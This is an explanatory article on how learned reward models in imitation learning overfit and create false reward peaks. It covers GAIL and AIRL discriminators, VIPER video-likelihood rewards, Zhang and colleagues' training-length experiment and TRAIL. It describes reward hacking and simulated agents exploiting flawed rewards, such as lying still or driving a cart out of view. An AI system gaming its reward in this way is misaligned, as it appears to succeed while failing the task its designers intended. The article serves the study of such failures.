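# Overfitted reward models in imitation learning and the false reward peaks that trap agents

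## How demonstrations become a reward, and what it means for that reward to overfit

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that writes text, learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. In one large family of methods, an algorithm first fits a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, to the recordings. The agent then practises by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, rather than copying the recordings directly. Its behaviour can be no better than the fitted reward. A reward function that follows the particulars of a few recordings too closely may give high scores to behaviour that is nothing like the expert's, and an agent that improves in small steps can get stuck there.

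The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. At each moment the agent is in a state $s$ (joint angles and speeds, say, or a camera image) and takes an action $a$. Its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, write the aim of learning as a policy that maximises the expected return

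$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For evaluation, researchers usually drop the discount and add up the task's real reward over one episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish. That sum is the true return. In imitation experiments the agent never sees it. What the agent has instead is a set of demonstrations: recorded trajectories of an expert doing the task, with or without the expert's actions.

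### Why learn a reward at all

Designers can write a reward by hand. Yu and colleagues note that for a standard simulated walking robot, designers combined a bonus for survival, a bonus for forward movement and a penalty for control effort. But a badly written formula can lead to reward hacking, where the agent collects reward without doing what the designer wanted. For many tasks, it is also much easier to show good behaviour than to define it.

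Given demonstrations, the simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Small errors can lead the agent into states the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, which leads it further away. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) compares cloning with a method based on a learned reward. On a simulated humanoid, cloning never got above 60% of expert performance, while the learned-reward method matched the expert with every amount of data tested. But on Reacher, another simulated control task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the learned-reward method.

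A learned reward helps because it can score any state, including those the agent reaches by mistake. *Overcoming Knowledge Barriers* (Zhang, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and cites an earlier comparison from the MAHALO project, which used demonstrations without actions and a separate set of other experience. One variant guessed the missing actions in the demonstrations. The other trained a crude reward model by labelling every demonstrated step with a 1, then used it to score the other experience. The second variant did much better even though its labels were less informative, apparently because it covered more states. This wide coverage also makes overfitting harmful, because the reward is most useful in states where there are no demonstrations to check it against.

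Many different rewards fit any set of demonstrations, and the training procedure picks one. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, where $s'$ is the next state, leaves the best policy unchanged. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses this older result to explain why a reward that accounts perfectly for the expert in one environment can fail in another.

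### The adversarial loop

Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, borrows its idea from the image generators that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained against a classifier. In imitation learning the classifier, or discriminator, takes a state-action pair and outputs $D(s,a)$, the probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label it the other way round; here a high $D$ always means "expert".) Training repeats four steps:

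1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Update the discriminator on a mixture of these pairs and expert pairs, so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss $-\mathbb{E}_{E}[\log D] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D)]$. The first average runs over expert pairs and the second over the agent's.
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward for each pair the agent visited.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward, and go back to the first step.

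In GAIL a single gradient step on the discriminator alternates with a single policy step, and the policy step comes with a limit on how far the new policy may depart from the old one. Put together, the two networks search for a balance point of

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{E}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D)] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H$ measures how random the policy is and $\lambda$ sets how much that randomness counts.

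The reward in step 3 can take different forms. GAIL uses $-\log(1-D)$, and Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), uses $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Both the loop and the reward are still in use. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) restates AIRL in the same form, and *Escaping the Verifier* applies the idea to language models, with one model both writing answers and comparing them with an expert's.

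To see what these rewards measure, suppose the discriminator is as good as it can be. Write $p_E$ for how often the expert visits a given state-action pair and $p_\pi$ for how often the agent does. (The full table of such frequencies is a policy's occupancy measure.) At that one pair, the discriminator's objective comes to

$$p_E \log D + p_\pi \log(1-D).$$

Setting the derivative $p_E/D - p_\pi/(1-D)$ to zero gives the result that Goodfellow and colleagues proved for image generators:

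$$D^* = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_\pi}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*} = \log\frac{p_E}{p_\pi}.$$

On the right is the log density ratio, which compares how common the pair is in expert data with how common it is in agent data. The expression to its left is the discriminator's logit, its output before conversion to a probability. AIRL uses this logit as its reward.

In a toy task with only two possible pairs, X and Y, the expert spends 80% of its time at X and the agent so far spends only 20%. At X, $p_E = 0.8$ and $p_\pi = 0.2$, which gives $D^* = 0.8$ and a logit of $\log 4 = 1.39$. At Y the frequencies swap and the logit is −1.39. (GAIL's form gives 1.61 at X and 0.22 at Y, so it is positive at both.) The policy shifts towards X. Once it spends half its time there, the logit at X has dropped to $\log 1.6 = 0.47$. At 80%, both logits are zero and the reward no longer favours either pair.

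If the reward were frozen at its first values, 1.39 at X and −1.39 at Y, the best policy would spend all its time at X, which the expert does not do. An adversarial reward indicates how the agent should change its current behavior, and it goes out of date as that behavior changes. Fu and colleagues raise the related objection to GAIL that once imitation has succeeded, its discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and is useless as a reward for training anything new. They instead build the discriminator as $D = e^{f}/(e^{f} + \pi(a|s))$, with the policy's own action probability filled in, so that $f$ remains meaningful when training ends.

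The choice of reward form also matters in practice. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained over 500,000 agents and found that AIRL's form worked best when the demonstrations came from another trained agent, but GAIL's worked best on the two tasks with human demonstrations. They suggest that an agent may be unable to match a human's behaviour exactly, and that AIRL's form heavily penalises visits to places the expert never went because it corresponds to a measure of mismatch with no upper limit, whereas GAIL's measure is bounded.

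### What finite data changes

The argument so far assumed that the discriminator had access to $p_E$ itself, but in practice it has only a sample, often a small one. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) follows common practice on simulated robots by keeping every twentieth step of ten 1,000-step demonstrations, which gives 500 expert pairs. The discriminator in the original GAIL experiments had two hidden layers of 100 units each, with 10,000 weights between those layers alone.

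When states and actions are continuous, the agent almost never reproduces an expert pair exactly. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) examined the effect of such non-overlapping samples in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, which studied image generators rather than imitation. The best possible discriminator on the training samples outputs 1 on every real example and 0 on every generated one, however close the two underlying distributions are. They show that a network with one hidden layer can separate the two sets, with a number of parameters that grows in proportion to the number of samples times the dimension of the data.

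Suppose the agent has become indistinguishable from the expert, so that the true density ratio is 1 everywhere and the correct logit is 0. A discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations might still output 0.999 on them and 0.001 on the agent's latest data, giving logits of +6.9 and −6.9. The reward then reflects only which pairs were in the demonstrations. The loss does not constrain scores between or beyond the training points, so those scores depend on how the network extrapolates. This is reward overfitting, which means fitting a learned reward to particulars of the demonstrations so that its scores become wrong on other behaviour.

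One obvious check for overfitting is to hold back some demonstrations. A discriminator that gives 0.99 on the demonstrations it trained on and 0.6 on fresh ones has memorised the training set. This check is useful but incomplete, because the fresh demonstrations are also expert behaviour and don't test how the reward scores a robot that has fallen over.

A discriminator that can memorise the demonstrations need not do so. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that training a discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would overfit it, but nobody trains it that far in practice. According to Thanh-Tung and colleagues, the discriminator cannot stay perfect as the two sets of samples become more alike if it gets a fixed number of updates per policy update and the learning rates are equal, though they prove this only for a linear case. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on their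 four easiest locomotion tasks with no explicit safeguard against overfitting. Safeguards such as gradient penalties, which keep the output from changing steeply with the input, mattered on the humanoid and on tasks with a five-fingered hand, and they mattered more with human demonstrations. The risk of overfitting therefore seems to be greater with harder tasks and quirkier data.

### Rewards from a likelihood alone

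A second family of methods does without agent data. It fits a probability model to the expert recordings and pays the agent according to how probable its behaviour is under that model. Zhang and colleagues use a version called VIPER, in which the model predicts video and the reward for each new frame $o_t$ is its log-likelihood given the frames before it:

$$r_t = \log p(o_t \mid o_{<t}).$$

The adversarial reward estimates the log density ratio, $\log p_E - \log p_\pi$, while a likelihood reward keeps something like the first term and drops the second. A likelihood reward is practical because one can train it once, before the policy exists, and then freeze it. Zhang and colleagues chose a likelihood reward partly to avoid the instability of adversarial training.

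Because the term is missing, however, the likelihood reward in the toy task is fixed at $\log 0.8 = -0.22$ for X and $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ for Y whatever the agent does, so the best policy goes to X every time. A bonus for randomness in the policy only partly corrects this. The training data also contain no failures to serve as negative examples, so nothing in the fit pushes a failure's score down.

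An overfitted discriminator separates the recorded demonstrations from everything else, even good imitations of them. An overfitted likelihood model instead raises the score of every frame in the demonstrations, even dull or awkward ones. A failing agent may produce some of these frames too, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' video-prediction experiment.

### Three training lengths

"It trained for too long" can refer to any of three numbers, and advice about one does not apply to the others.

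| Training length | What it counts | Values in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-training steps | Gradient steps spent fitting a reward before freezing it | 500 or 1,000 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Update ratio | Discriminator updates per policy update | 1 in GAIL; likewise 1 per generator update in Goodfellow and colleagues |
| Policy-training steps | Steps the policy spends learning from a given reward | 500,000 or 1 million steps in the environment (Zhang and colleagues); a single policy update in GAIL, after which the reward changes |

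Zhang and colleagues stopped training the reward after at most 1,000 steps and, in the same experiments, let the policy learn from it for up to a million. Stopping reward training early limits how wrong the reward can become. Ending policy training early instead would leave the reward's errors in place and give the policy less time to find them.

The update ratio sets how many discriminator updates are made per policy update, not when reward training ends. At a ratio of 1, a run with a million policy updates also has a million discriminator updates, far more than any reward-training budget in the table, but the agent data keep changing during the run. A higher ratio is not always worse. When Orsini and colleagues doubled the number of discriminator batches, performance on the hand-manipulation tasks rose slightly.

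### Checking a learned reward against the true one

In a simulator, where the true reward is available, a researcher can test a learned reward directly. Collect a number of trajectories. For each one, add up the learned reward and, separately, the true reward. Then compute the correlation between the two sums across trajectories:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\hat{R}, R)}{\sigma_{\hat{R}}\,\sigma_{R}},$$

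where $\hat{R}$ is the learned return, $R$ the true return and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. A value near 1 means that trajectories with a higher learned return are reliably better at the task.

The correlation between learned and true returns depends heavily on the trajectories in the test. Expert trajectories are all good, so their true returns barely differ. Suppose the learned return equals the true return plus a random error with a standard deviation of 50. If the experts' true returns have a standard deviation of 5, the correlation is $5/\sqrt{5^2 + 50^2}$, or about 0.10. On a mixed collection whose true returns have a standard deviation of 300, the same errors give a correlation of about 0.99. Testing on expert data alone can therefore make a usable reward look worthless. It can also miss a terrible reward that overrates failures, because the test includes no failures to score. Zhang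 and colleagues ran the test on both expert trajectories and a replay buffer, a store of past experience with far more varied behaviour.

Even a varied test has limits. The correlation is an average over the trajectories in the collection, so a small region of very wrong scores barely changes it if few trajectories pass through that region. A policy in training may well move directly toward it. For adversarial rewards, the result also depends on when the test is run. After perfect imitation, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so trajectories of equal length all get the same learned return and the correlation is undefined. The test also needs the true reward, which people lack when they turn to imitation learning outside a simulator.

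### False peaks

A false peak is a region of poor behaviour with a higher learned reward than anything nearby. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the policy network and $\hat{J}(\theta)$ the policy's expected learned return. At a false peak $\theta_0$, every small change to the weights lowers $\hat{J}$, while the true return is far below the expert's. Most policy training takes small steps in the direction that raises $\hat{J}$ fastest, but at $\theta_0$ no direction raises it.

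This can happen even when the learned reward ranks the best behaviour highest. Imagine a robot hand that should open a door, in episodes of 100 steps. Resting against the handle earns 5 per step under the learned reward, or 500 in total. Working the handle earns 2 per step for 20 steps, and the open door then earns 8 per step, for a total of 680. A failed attempt takes the same 20 steps, after which the hand returns to resting, for a total of 440. Attempts therefore beat resting on average only if more than a quarter of them succeed. A beginner that succeeds one time in a hundred averages about 442 when it tries and 500 when it doesn't, so each update makes it try less often and get less of the practice that might have raised its success rate.

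The agent can leave a false peak if something moves it a long way at once, such as restarting from a policy that already opens doors occasionally. It can also leave if the reward changes, which should happen in the adversarial loop. As the agent stays at one spot, $p_\pi$ rises there and the density ratio falls. With $p_E$ at 0.2, a rise in $p_\pi$ from 0.2 to 0.8 takes the logit from 0 to −1.39. A discriminator that keeps learning can therefore lower a peak while the agent is on it, provided it estimates the ratio reasonably well. A frozen reward doesn't change, so its false peaks stay in place for as long as the policy trains.

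## A video-prediction reward trained for too many steps

Zhang and colleagues ran the best-documented experiment on how long to train a learned reward. They trained the same video-prediction model on the same recordings for six lengths of time and compared the resulting reward with the true one each time. The two rewards agreed well up to 1,000 training steps, then diverged. The learned reward was a likelihood under the frozen model, and the experiment used no discriminator.

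Zhang and colleagues wanted robots to learn from video alone, without a record of the expert's actions. They started from their earlier algorithm, AIME (Action Inference by Maximising Evidence), which relies on a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera will show after each action. AIME infers the actions that would make an expert video most likely and trains the policy to choose them. This is close to behavioural cloning and has the same weakness away from the recorded states, so they added a learned reward and let the robot practise. They called the combined method AIME-v2 when they first posted it in April 2024, and AIME-NoB in the 2025 journal version.

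### A reward for predictable video

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) had proposed the reward a year earlier in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, calling it VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards). The reward for each new frame $o_t$ from the agent's camera is $\log p(o_t \mid o_{<t})$, the frame's log-likelihood given the frames before it. The earlier frames matter because a single picture of a raised leg does not show whether the leg is moving.

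Escontrela and colleagues note that the most probable video is not necessarily a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 1,000 flips should give about 600 heads, but the single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads in a row, which practically never happens. Similarly, the most probable image under a model of handwritten digits is often an empty background. An agent that only maximises likelihood seeks the most probable video, even if it is as atypical as 1,000 heads. They also warn that such a reward can make the agent settle early on a local optimum.

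Their answer is to match the whole distribution of expert videos. Let $q$ be the distribution of videos that the agent produces and $p$ the model's. The mismatch between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[-\log p(o_{1:T})\right] - H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy, or variety, of the agent's videos. To make the mismatch small, the agent has to collect VIPER reward and also keep its behaviour varied. The quantity that this formula averages is $\log q - \log p$, which is the log density ratio with its sign reversed, taken over whole videos. The entropy term therefore supplies what a plain likelihood reward lacks. In practice Escontrela and colleagues replaced the entropy with an exploration bonus of weight $\beta$. One version of the bonus rewards the agent for reaching states where several predictive models disagree about what comes next. When they set $\beta$ to zero,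 the agent's behaviour collapsed. With the bonus, agents came close to expert performance on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies such as two-legged walkers and carts with poles.

Zhang and colleagues used a smaller design. Escontrela and colleagues had trained one transformer on 50 expert episodes for each of the 15 control tasks, 750 in all. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate and simpler model for each task, on ten episodes of 500 frames. The model keeps a running summary of the video, called a latent state and written here as $h_t$. For each frame it

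1. predicts the next summary from the last one,
2. corrects that prediction after seeing the actual frame, and
3. redraws the frame from the corrected summary.

The world model in AIME works the same way, except that it also takes the robot's actions as input. A frame's contribution to the model's score is

$$\log p(o_t \mid h_t) - \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(h_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)\,\big\|\,p(h_t \mid h_{t-1})\,\big].$$

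The left-hand term is high when the model redraws the frame accurately. The KL term penalizes surprise, and the penalty grows with the size of the correction in step 2. Adding up these contributions over a video and averaging over the model's random summaries gives a lower bound on the video's log-likelihood. Zhang and colleagues used this bound to compute the reward.

The raw numbers are large, so the researchers compressed them with the symlog function, $\mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(1+|x|)$, which turns −1,000 into −6.9 and −10,000 into −9.2. They also left out the exploration bonus, reasoning that AIME's imitation loss already guides the agent towards the task, and kept only a small bonus for randomness in the policy.

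### Six training lengths

Zhang and colleagues found that such a powerful model overfits easily when trained from scratch on so little data. To show this, they trained it for 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 100,000 gradient steps. They then scored the expert trajectories it was trained on and trajectories from a replay buffer from their earlier work, and plotted each trajectory's learned reward against its true reward.

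Each gradient step on a control task used 50 clips of 50 frames. That is 2,500 frames, half of the 5,000 in the ten demonstrations, so two steps amount to one pass through the data.

| Gradient steps | Passes through the demonstrations | Learned reward against true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | Good correlation |
| 500 | 250 | Good correlation; candidate for the best model |
| 1,000 | 500 | Good correlation; candidate for the best model |
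| 2,000, 5,000 and 100,000 | 1,000, 2,500 and 50,000 | Correlation gradually lost |

With up to 1,000 training steps, the relation was nearly linear for trajectories of middling quality. Zhang and colleagues chose 500 steps for the control tasks and 1,000 for Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, where they had 50 demonstrations of 100 frames each. The Meta-World batches were smaller, at 16 clips of 64 frames, so 1,000 steps come to about 205 passes through the data, close to the 250 for the control tasks. The number of passes is therefore probably a better guide for other datasets than the number of steps, though the right number will still depend on the model and the learning rate.

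Beyond 1,000 steps, the reward for expert trajectories kept rising, and the reward for very poor trajectories rose too, relative to the rest. Zhang and colleagues do not report a rising correlation among the expert trajectories, so their higher rewards do not show that the model was getting better at telling good experts from slightly worse ones.

The 2024 version also did not train a policy on each of the six rewards. Zhang and colleagues infer from the plots that the overfitted reward has a sharp local maximum in the low-performance region, which an agent can hardly leave. The inference is sensible, since a beginner's behaviour starts in that region, but the plots do not show how much worse a policy would do on the 100,000-step reward than on the 500-step one. Training policies on all six rewards would test this directly, and it is feasible. Fitting the reward takes negligible time and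 each control run takes about 40 GPU hours, so three runs per reward would take roughly 720 GPU hours for one task.

### The frames before the robot gets up

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the first few frames of each demonstration, which show the robot lying on the ground after a reset. Longer training raises the likelihood of every frame in the demonstrations, including these. Poor trajectories in the replay buffer look much like these opening frames, because they mostly show a robot stuck near its starting position and struggling on the ground. The agent earns reward frame by frame, so ten frames of lying on the ground at the start of a demonstration can make it rewarding for the agent to lie there for 500.

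One difficulty with this explanation is that the reward is supposed to depend on the earlier frames, and no expert stays down for long. A model that made full use of the history would give a very low probability to a robot still on the ground after 200 frames. The form of the score suggests why the history may not help much. Only the penalty for surprise compares a frame with what came before, and a motionless robot causes little surprise from one frame to the next. The redrawing term mainly depends on whether the model can reproduce the picture, and after thousands of passes it can reproduce a picture of a robot on the ground very well. For their own model, Escontrela and colleagues expect a reward that uses no earlier frames to lead to stationary behaviour on many tasks, and they found that longer histories helped, up to a point.

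This failure counts as reward overfitting in the sense defined earlier, though one could question the term. Held-out demonstrations would also begin with the robot on the ground, so a model that gives those frames a high likelihood is not wrong about experts. The fault appears only when someone uses the likelihood as a reward and an agent produces more of those frames than any expert would.

A density ratio would penalise the same frames, however familiar they look. If experts spend 2% of their time lying on the ground and a stuck agent spends all of its time there, the log ratio for those frames is $\log(0.02/1) = -3.9$.

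The most obvious test would be to cut the opening frames from the recordings, refit the model for 100,000 steps and see whether the high scores for lying down disappear. The 2024 version does not include this test, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

### A worked example of the valley

An invented example with three behaviours shows how this kind of reward could trap a policy. Each episode lasts 500 frames, and the numbers are totals per episode.

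| Behaviour | True return | Learned return after short training | Learned return after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on the ground | 0 | 250 | 1,500 |
| Clumsy gait | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Running | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

After short training, the learned reward is wrong about lying, which earns 0.5 per frame when it should earn nothing. But the order is right. A robot that gets up and staggers doubles its learned return, and doubles it again when it starts to run. The correlation with the true return is

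$$\rho_{\text{early}} = \frac{500 \times (1000 - 250)}{\sqrt{500{,}000 \times 291{,}667}} \approx 0.98.$$

The clumsy gait's true return equals the average, so its term in the numerator is zero. The two numbers under the root are the sums of squared deviations of the true and learned returns from their means.

After long training, both kinds of behaviour that appear in the recordings have gained. Lying now earns 3 per frame and running earns 4, while the clumsy gait, which no expert ever showed, earns 0.5. The correlation falls to

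$$\rho_{\text{late}} = \frac{500 \times (2000 - 1500)}{\sqrt{500{,}000 \times 1{,}625{,}000}} \approx 0.28.$$

Running is still the best behaviour under the learned reward, and its absolute margin over the gait is larger than before. But when a robot on the ground learns to stagger, its learned return drops from 1,500 to 250, so policy updates push it back to lying down. To reach running, it would have to go there straight from lying, which small changes to a network's weights will hardly ever produce.

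The example assumes that the clumsy gait loses reward in absolute terms, which is plausible because probabilities sum to one, so a model that assigns more probability to the recorded frames has less left for others. Zhang and colleagues report only that poor trajectories gained relative to the rest. The argument doesn't depend on this assumption, because if the gait's reward had stayed at 500, the robot would still give up 1,000 by leaving the ground.

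### An imitation loss that helps the policy leave

Stopping the reward's training early did not remove the trap. Zhang and colleagues describe a preference for stationary behaviour as an inherent problem of the VIPER reward. On the control tasks, they trained the reward for only 500 steps and tested what happens when the policy has little besides that reward to learn from.

In the full method the policy maximises a sum,

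$$L_{\text{imitation}} + w\,V.$$

Here $L_{\text{imitation}}$ measures how well the policy's actions explain the expert videos, $V$ is the expected learned return from the agent's own experience, and the weight $w$ is 0.1. They compared this with two reduced variants:

- One variant dropped the imitation loss during practice. Its policy had still trained on that loss beforehand, so it did not begin as a complete novice.
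- The other followed the original VIPER recipe, with the learned reward and an exploration bonus but no imitation loss.

Neither variant learned good behaviour reliably. The one with a head start partly solved the walking tasks, but its performance depended strongly on the random seed. Each result averages only three seeds, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The imitation loss helps because $V$ and $L_{\text{imitation}}$ seldom level off at the same policy. At a false peak, no small change to the policy raises $V$, but a small change can still raise $L_{\text{imitation}}$ if the policy does not yet reproduce what the expert did. The reset frames may be useful for this. A recording that starts with the robot on the ground goes on to show it getting up, and AIME infers which actions would do that. So the frames that cause the high reward for lying on the ground also help the policy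 learn to get up. If this is right, trimming them from the recordings could fix the reward but weaken the imitation loss.

The VIPER variant did poorly here, but Escontrela and colleagues got near-expert results using only the VIPER reward and an exploration bonus. They had five times as many demonstrations per task, a single video model trained on all 15 tasks, and different reinforcement learning algorithms, any of which could account for the difference. The comparison shows only that 500 training steps and an exploration bonus were not enough with ten demonstrations and this latent model.

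It is also unclear whether early stopping was necessary. Zhang and colleagues tested the 500-step reward with and without the imitation loss, but did not test the 100,000-step reward either way. A strong enough imitation loss might let a policy succeed with the worse reward too.

The flawed reward still helped. Without it, AIME learned only from the recordings and made no progress on the harder tasks, such as running with the two-legged walker. Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on that task. Small values slowed learning, and values well above the default sped it up without making it unstable. The policy could therefore rely heavily on the reward when the imitation loss was also in place, although it could not safely use the reward alone.

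The imitation loss had its own overfitting problem, in the world model rather than the reward. When the robot began to practise, Zhang and colleagues kept training the world model on the new experience, which at first consisted of a few similar trajectories. The model came to give a high likelihood to anything resembling them, and because the imitation loss uses that likelihood, policy training quickly diverged. They fixed this by drawing half of every batch from the large and varied dataset used for pretraining. On the walker, without the old data, the robot started learning only once it had collected enough new experience. The same fix would not work for the VIPER model, because adding varied failures to its training data would raise the likelihood of failures, and so their reward.

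### Pictures in which nothing moves

The full method failed on one task, cartpole-swingup, even with an early-stopped reward and the imitation loss. In this task, a pole hangs from a cart on a rail, and the agent has to swing it upright by moving the cart sideways. The policy learned to drive the cart out of the camera's view, leaving a static picture to which the video model assigned a high likelihood.

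This false peak probably arises because an empty scene is easy to predict. Nothing in the scene changes, and the model can redraw the background, which appears in every frame it trained on. The peak probably does not come from frames in the recordings, since an expert who has to keep the pole balanced has no reason to leave the picture. The imitation loss trains the policy only on the expert's frames, so it does not help once the cart is gone. That would explain why the loss got robots off the ground but did not bring the cart back, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

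When Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned reward with the true one, the method performed well on cartpole-swingup, so the fault lay in the learned reward and not in the policy's ability to learn the task. The same replacement worked for a four-legged robot that had also made little progress, but they suspect a different cause there. They think that because the robot is symmetrical, the model cannot determine from an image of it on the ground, where it starts, which leg an action will move, and so fails to infer the actions. They did not report how the length of reward training affects the cart's behaviour, so there is no evidence that training the reward for fewer than 500 steps would have kept the cart in view.

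Zhang and colleagues write that the original VIPER paper discusses a similar phenomenon. In that paper, Escontrela and colleagues describe robots that stay still, and their main text does not mention a cart leaving the picture. On a set of robot-arm tasks called RLBench, their video model gave high likelihoods to stationary trajectories, and the resulting policies rarely moved or touched anything. They suspected that the demonstrations were partly responsible, because the arm starts slowly and the simulator records frames in quick succession, so neighbouring frames look almost identical. A model can do well on such data by predicting no change.

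They fixed this by using only every fourth frame to train the model and compute rewards. An arm that accelerates steadily from rest moves sixteen times as far in its first four frame intervals as in its first one, so the motion becomes much harder to ignore. They also tried a different kind of predictive model, which makes a single prediction even when several futures are possible. Agents trained on it often ended up in a stationary pose that earned a high reward.

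Atari Pong is a clearer example of a reward that overfit to a detail of its training videos. The expert never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was zero in every video. When an agent in training let the opponent score, the scoreboard no longer matched the training videos, the reward became noisier, and the agent played more erratically. Escontrela and colleagues masked the scoreboard when training the video model, and the policies became more stable and scored better.

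Both remedies change the recordings rather than the training length. Unlike choosing a training length by correlation, they do not require the true reward, as long as someone notices the detail that causes the problem.

### Checking only the best and the worst behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) extends the frozen video reward to experts that look different from the learner. Its method, XIPER, lets a grey robot learn from videos of an orange one, or a thick robot from videos of a thinner one. One network redraws the learner's frames in the expert's style, and a VIPER-type model, trained on 50 expert episodes per task, scores the redrawn frames. Both networks stay frozen while the policy trains.

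Yang and colleagues checked the learned reward against the true one on 100 trajectories from random and expert policies in Cheetah-run, a task in which a simulated two-legged animal has to run. The learned and true returns correlated closely. Escontrela and colleagues had similarly compared expert with random behaviour, using 40 trajectories.

Such a check would not have caught the problem in the invented example. Without the clumsy gait, only two points remain. Lying down gets 1,500 from the overfitted reward and has a true return of 0, while running gets 2,000 and has a true return of 1,000. The line through these points slopes upwards, so the correlation is exactly 1. Adding more random and expert trajectories would turn the points into clusters but barely change the correlation, because the valley lies between them, where the check has no data.

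Yang and colleagues also scored episodes from a real robot arm, using expert videos from simulation only. The learned and true rewards again followed similar trends, but the arm was moving at random, and they did not train a policy on it.

None of this shows that XIPER's reward has a valley. Policies trained on it for 10 million steps in simulation beat the alternatives on most tasks, which is better evidence than a correlation. One result does suggest that the reward for behaviour between poor and good is worth checking. Removing the exploration bonus improved performance on some tasks but made it much worse on Cheetah-run, the task on which Yang and colleagues had checked the reward. The agent may need the bonus to get past a dip in reward between poor and good behaviour, or it may just be slow to discover running without it. They did not vary the length of reward training, so their results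 don't help to separate the two explanations. Scoring trajectories from half-trained policies would help, and any training run in a simulator already produces them.

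## Discriminators that recognise the expert by irrelevant details

An adversarial discriminator can lower a false peak once the agent settles there, but only if it distinguishes the agent from the expert by behaviour. Camera images of the two can also differ in lighting, background, gripper colour or the starting positions of objects. A discriminator can separate them perfectly by such details and give a reward that has nothing to do with the task.

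*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in simulated robot manipulation and proposed a method called TRAIL. Human operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by steering a robot arm with a hand controller. The discriminator received small camera images and sensor readings but not the operators' actions. The true reward was 1 for each step on which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode.

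### Why the reward stops tracking the task

Early in training, the agent waves its arm while the expert lifts blocks, so a discriminator can tell them apart by their behaviour. As the agent improves, that difference shrinks but the irrelevant ones remain, and using them becomes the easiest way for the discriminator to keep reducing its loss.

The density ratio shows this directly. Suppose an image has a task part $c$, such as the height of the block, and an irrelevant part $n$, such as the brightness, and that the two are independent. The ideal logit is then

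$$\log\frac{p_E(c)}{p_\pi(c)} + \log\frac{p_E(n)}{p_\pi(n)}.$$

The first term goes to zero as the agent learns, but the second never does if the agent can't change the lighting. Żołna and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in robotics than in image generation, because an image generator controls every pixel its discriminator sees and can remove such differences, while a robot arm can't.

A constant second term can weaken the reward signal even though it affects all the agent's behaviour equally, because GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, flattens out when the logit is very negative. Suppose the task part of the logit is +1 for a good frame and −1 for a bad one. Without any irrelevant difference, the rewards are 1.31 and 0.31. If the brightness adds −7 to both logits, the rewards are about 0.0025 and 0.0003, and the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.002. The discriminator's loss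 is also close to zero by then, so learning about the block would barely reduce it.

Żołna and colleagues found that discriminators recognised the expert by irrelevant details even where the researchers had not planted any visual difference. In one task, a robot arm had to lift a red block while a blue and a green block lay nearby. Ordinary discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. General regularisation could not prevent this, because a discriminator has to locate the red block to reward lifting it, and a network that can locate the red block can also locate the other two.

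To check the explanation, the researchers started the agent's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use positions to tell the agent from the expert. They still evaluated the agent on new positions. A version of GAIL that had done badly with the extra blocks now did much better.

### Held-out demonstrations and an oracle

Żołna and colleagues also collected 25 demonstrations that the discriminator never trained on. In the task with extra blocks, the GAIL discriminator's scores approached 1 for its training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 for the held-out ones, so it classified these human demonstrations as agent data. The TRAIL discriminator gave both groups similar scores throughout training.

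The discriminator gives too little reward to good behaviour it has not seen, whereas the reward in the video-prediction experiment was too high for failures. The agent therefore faces a low, nearly flat reward more often than a false peak, and gets little indication of how to improve.

To test the reward from a discriminator that separates expert and agent frames perfectly, the researchers replaced the discriminator with an oracle that gave 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every agent frame. On the plain lifting task, agents trained with the oracle ended up with roughly half of TRAIL's reward. With the extra blocks, they scored below 5 out of 200 and made no progress.

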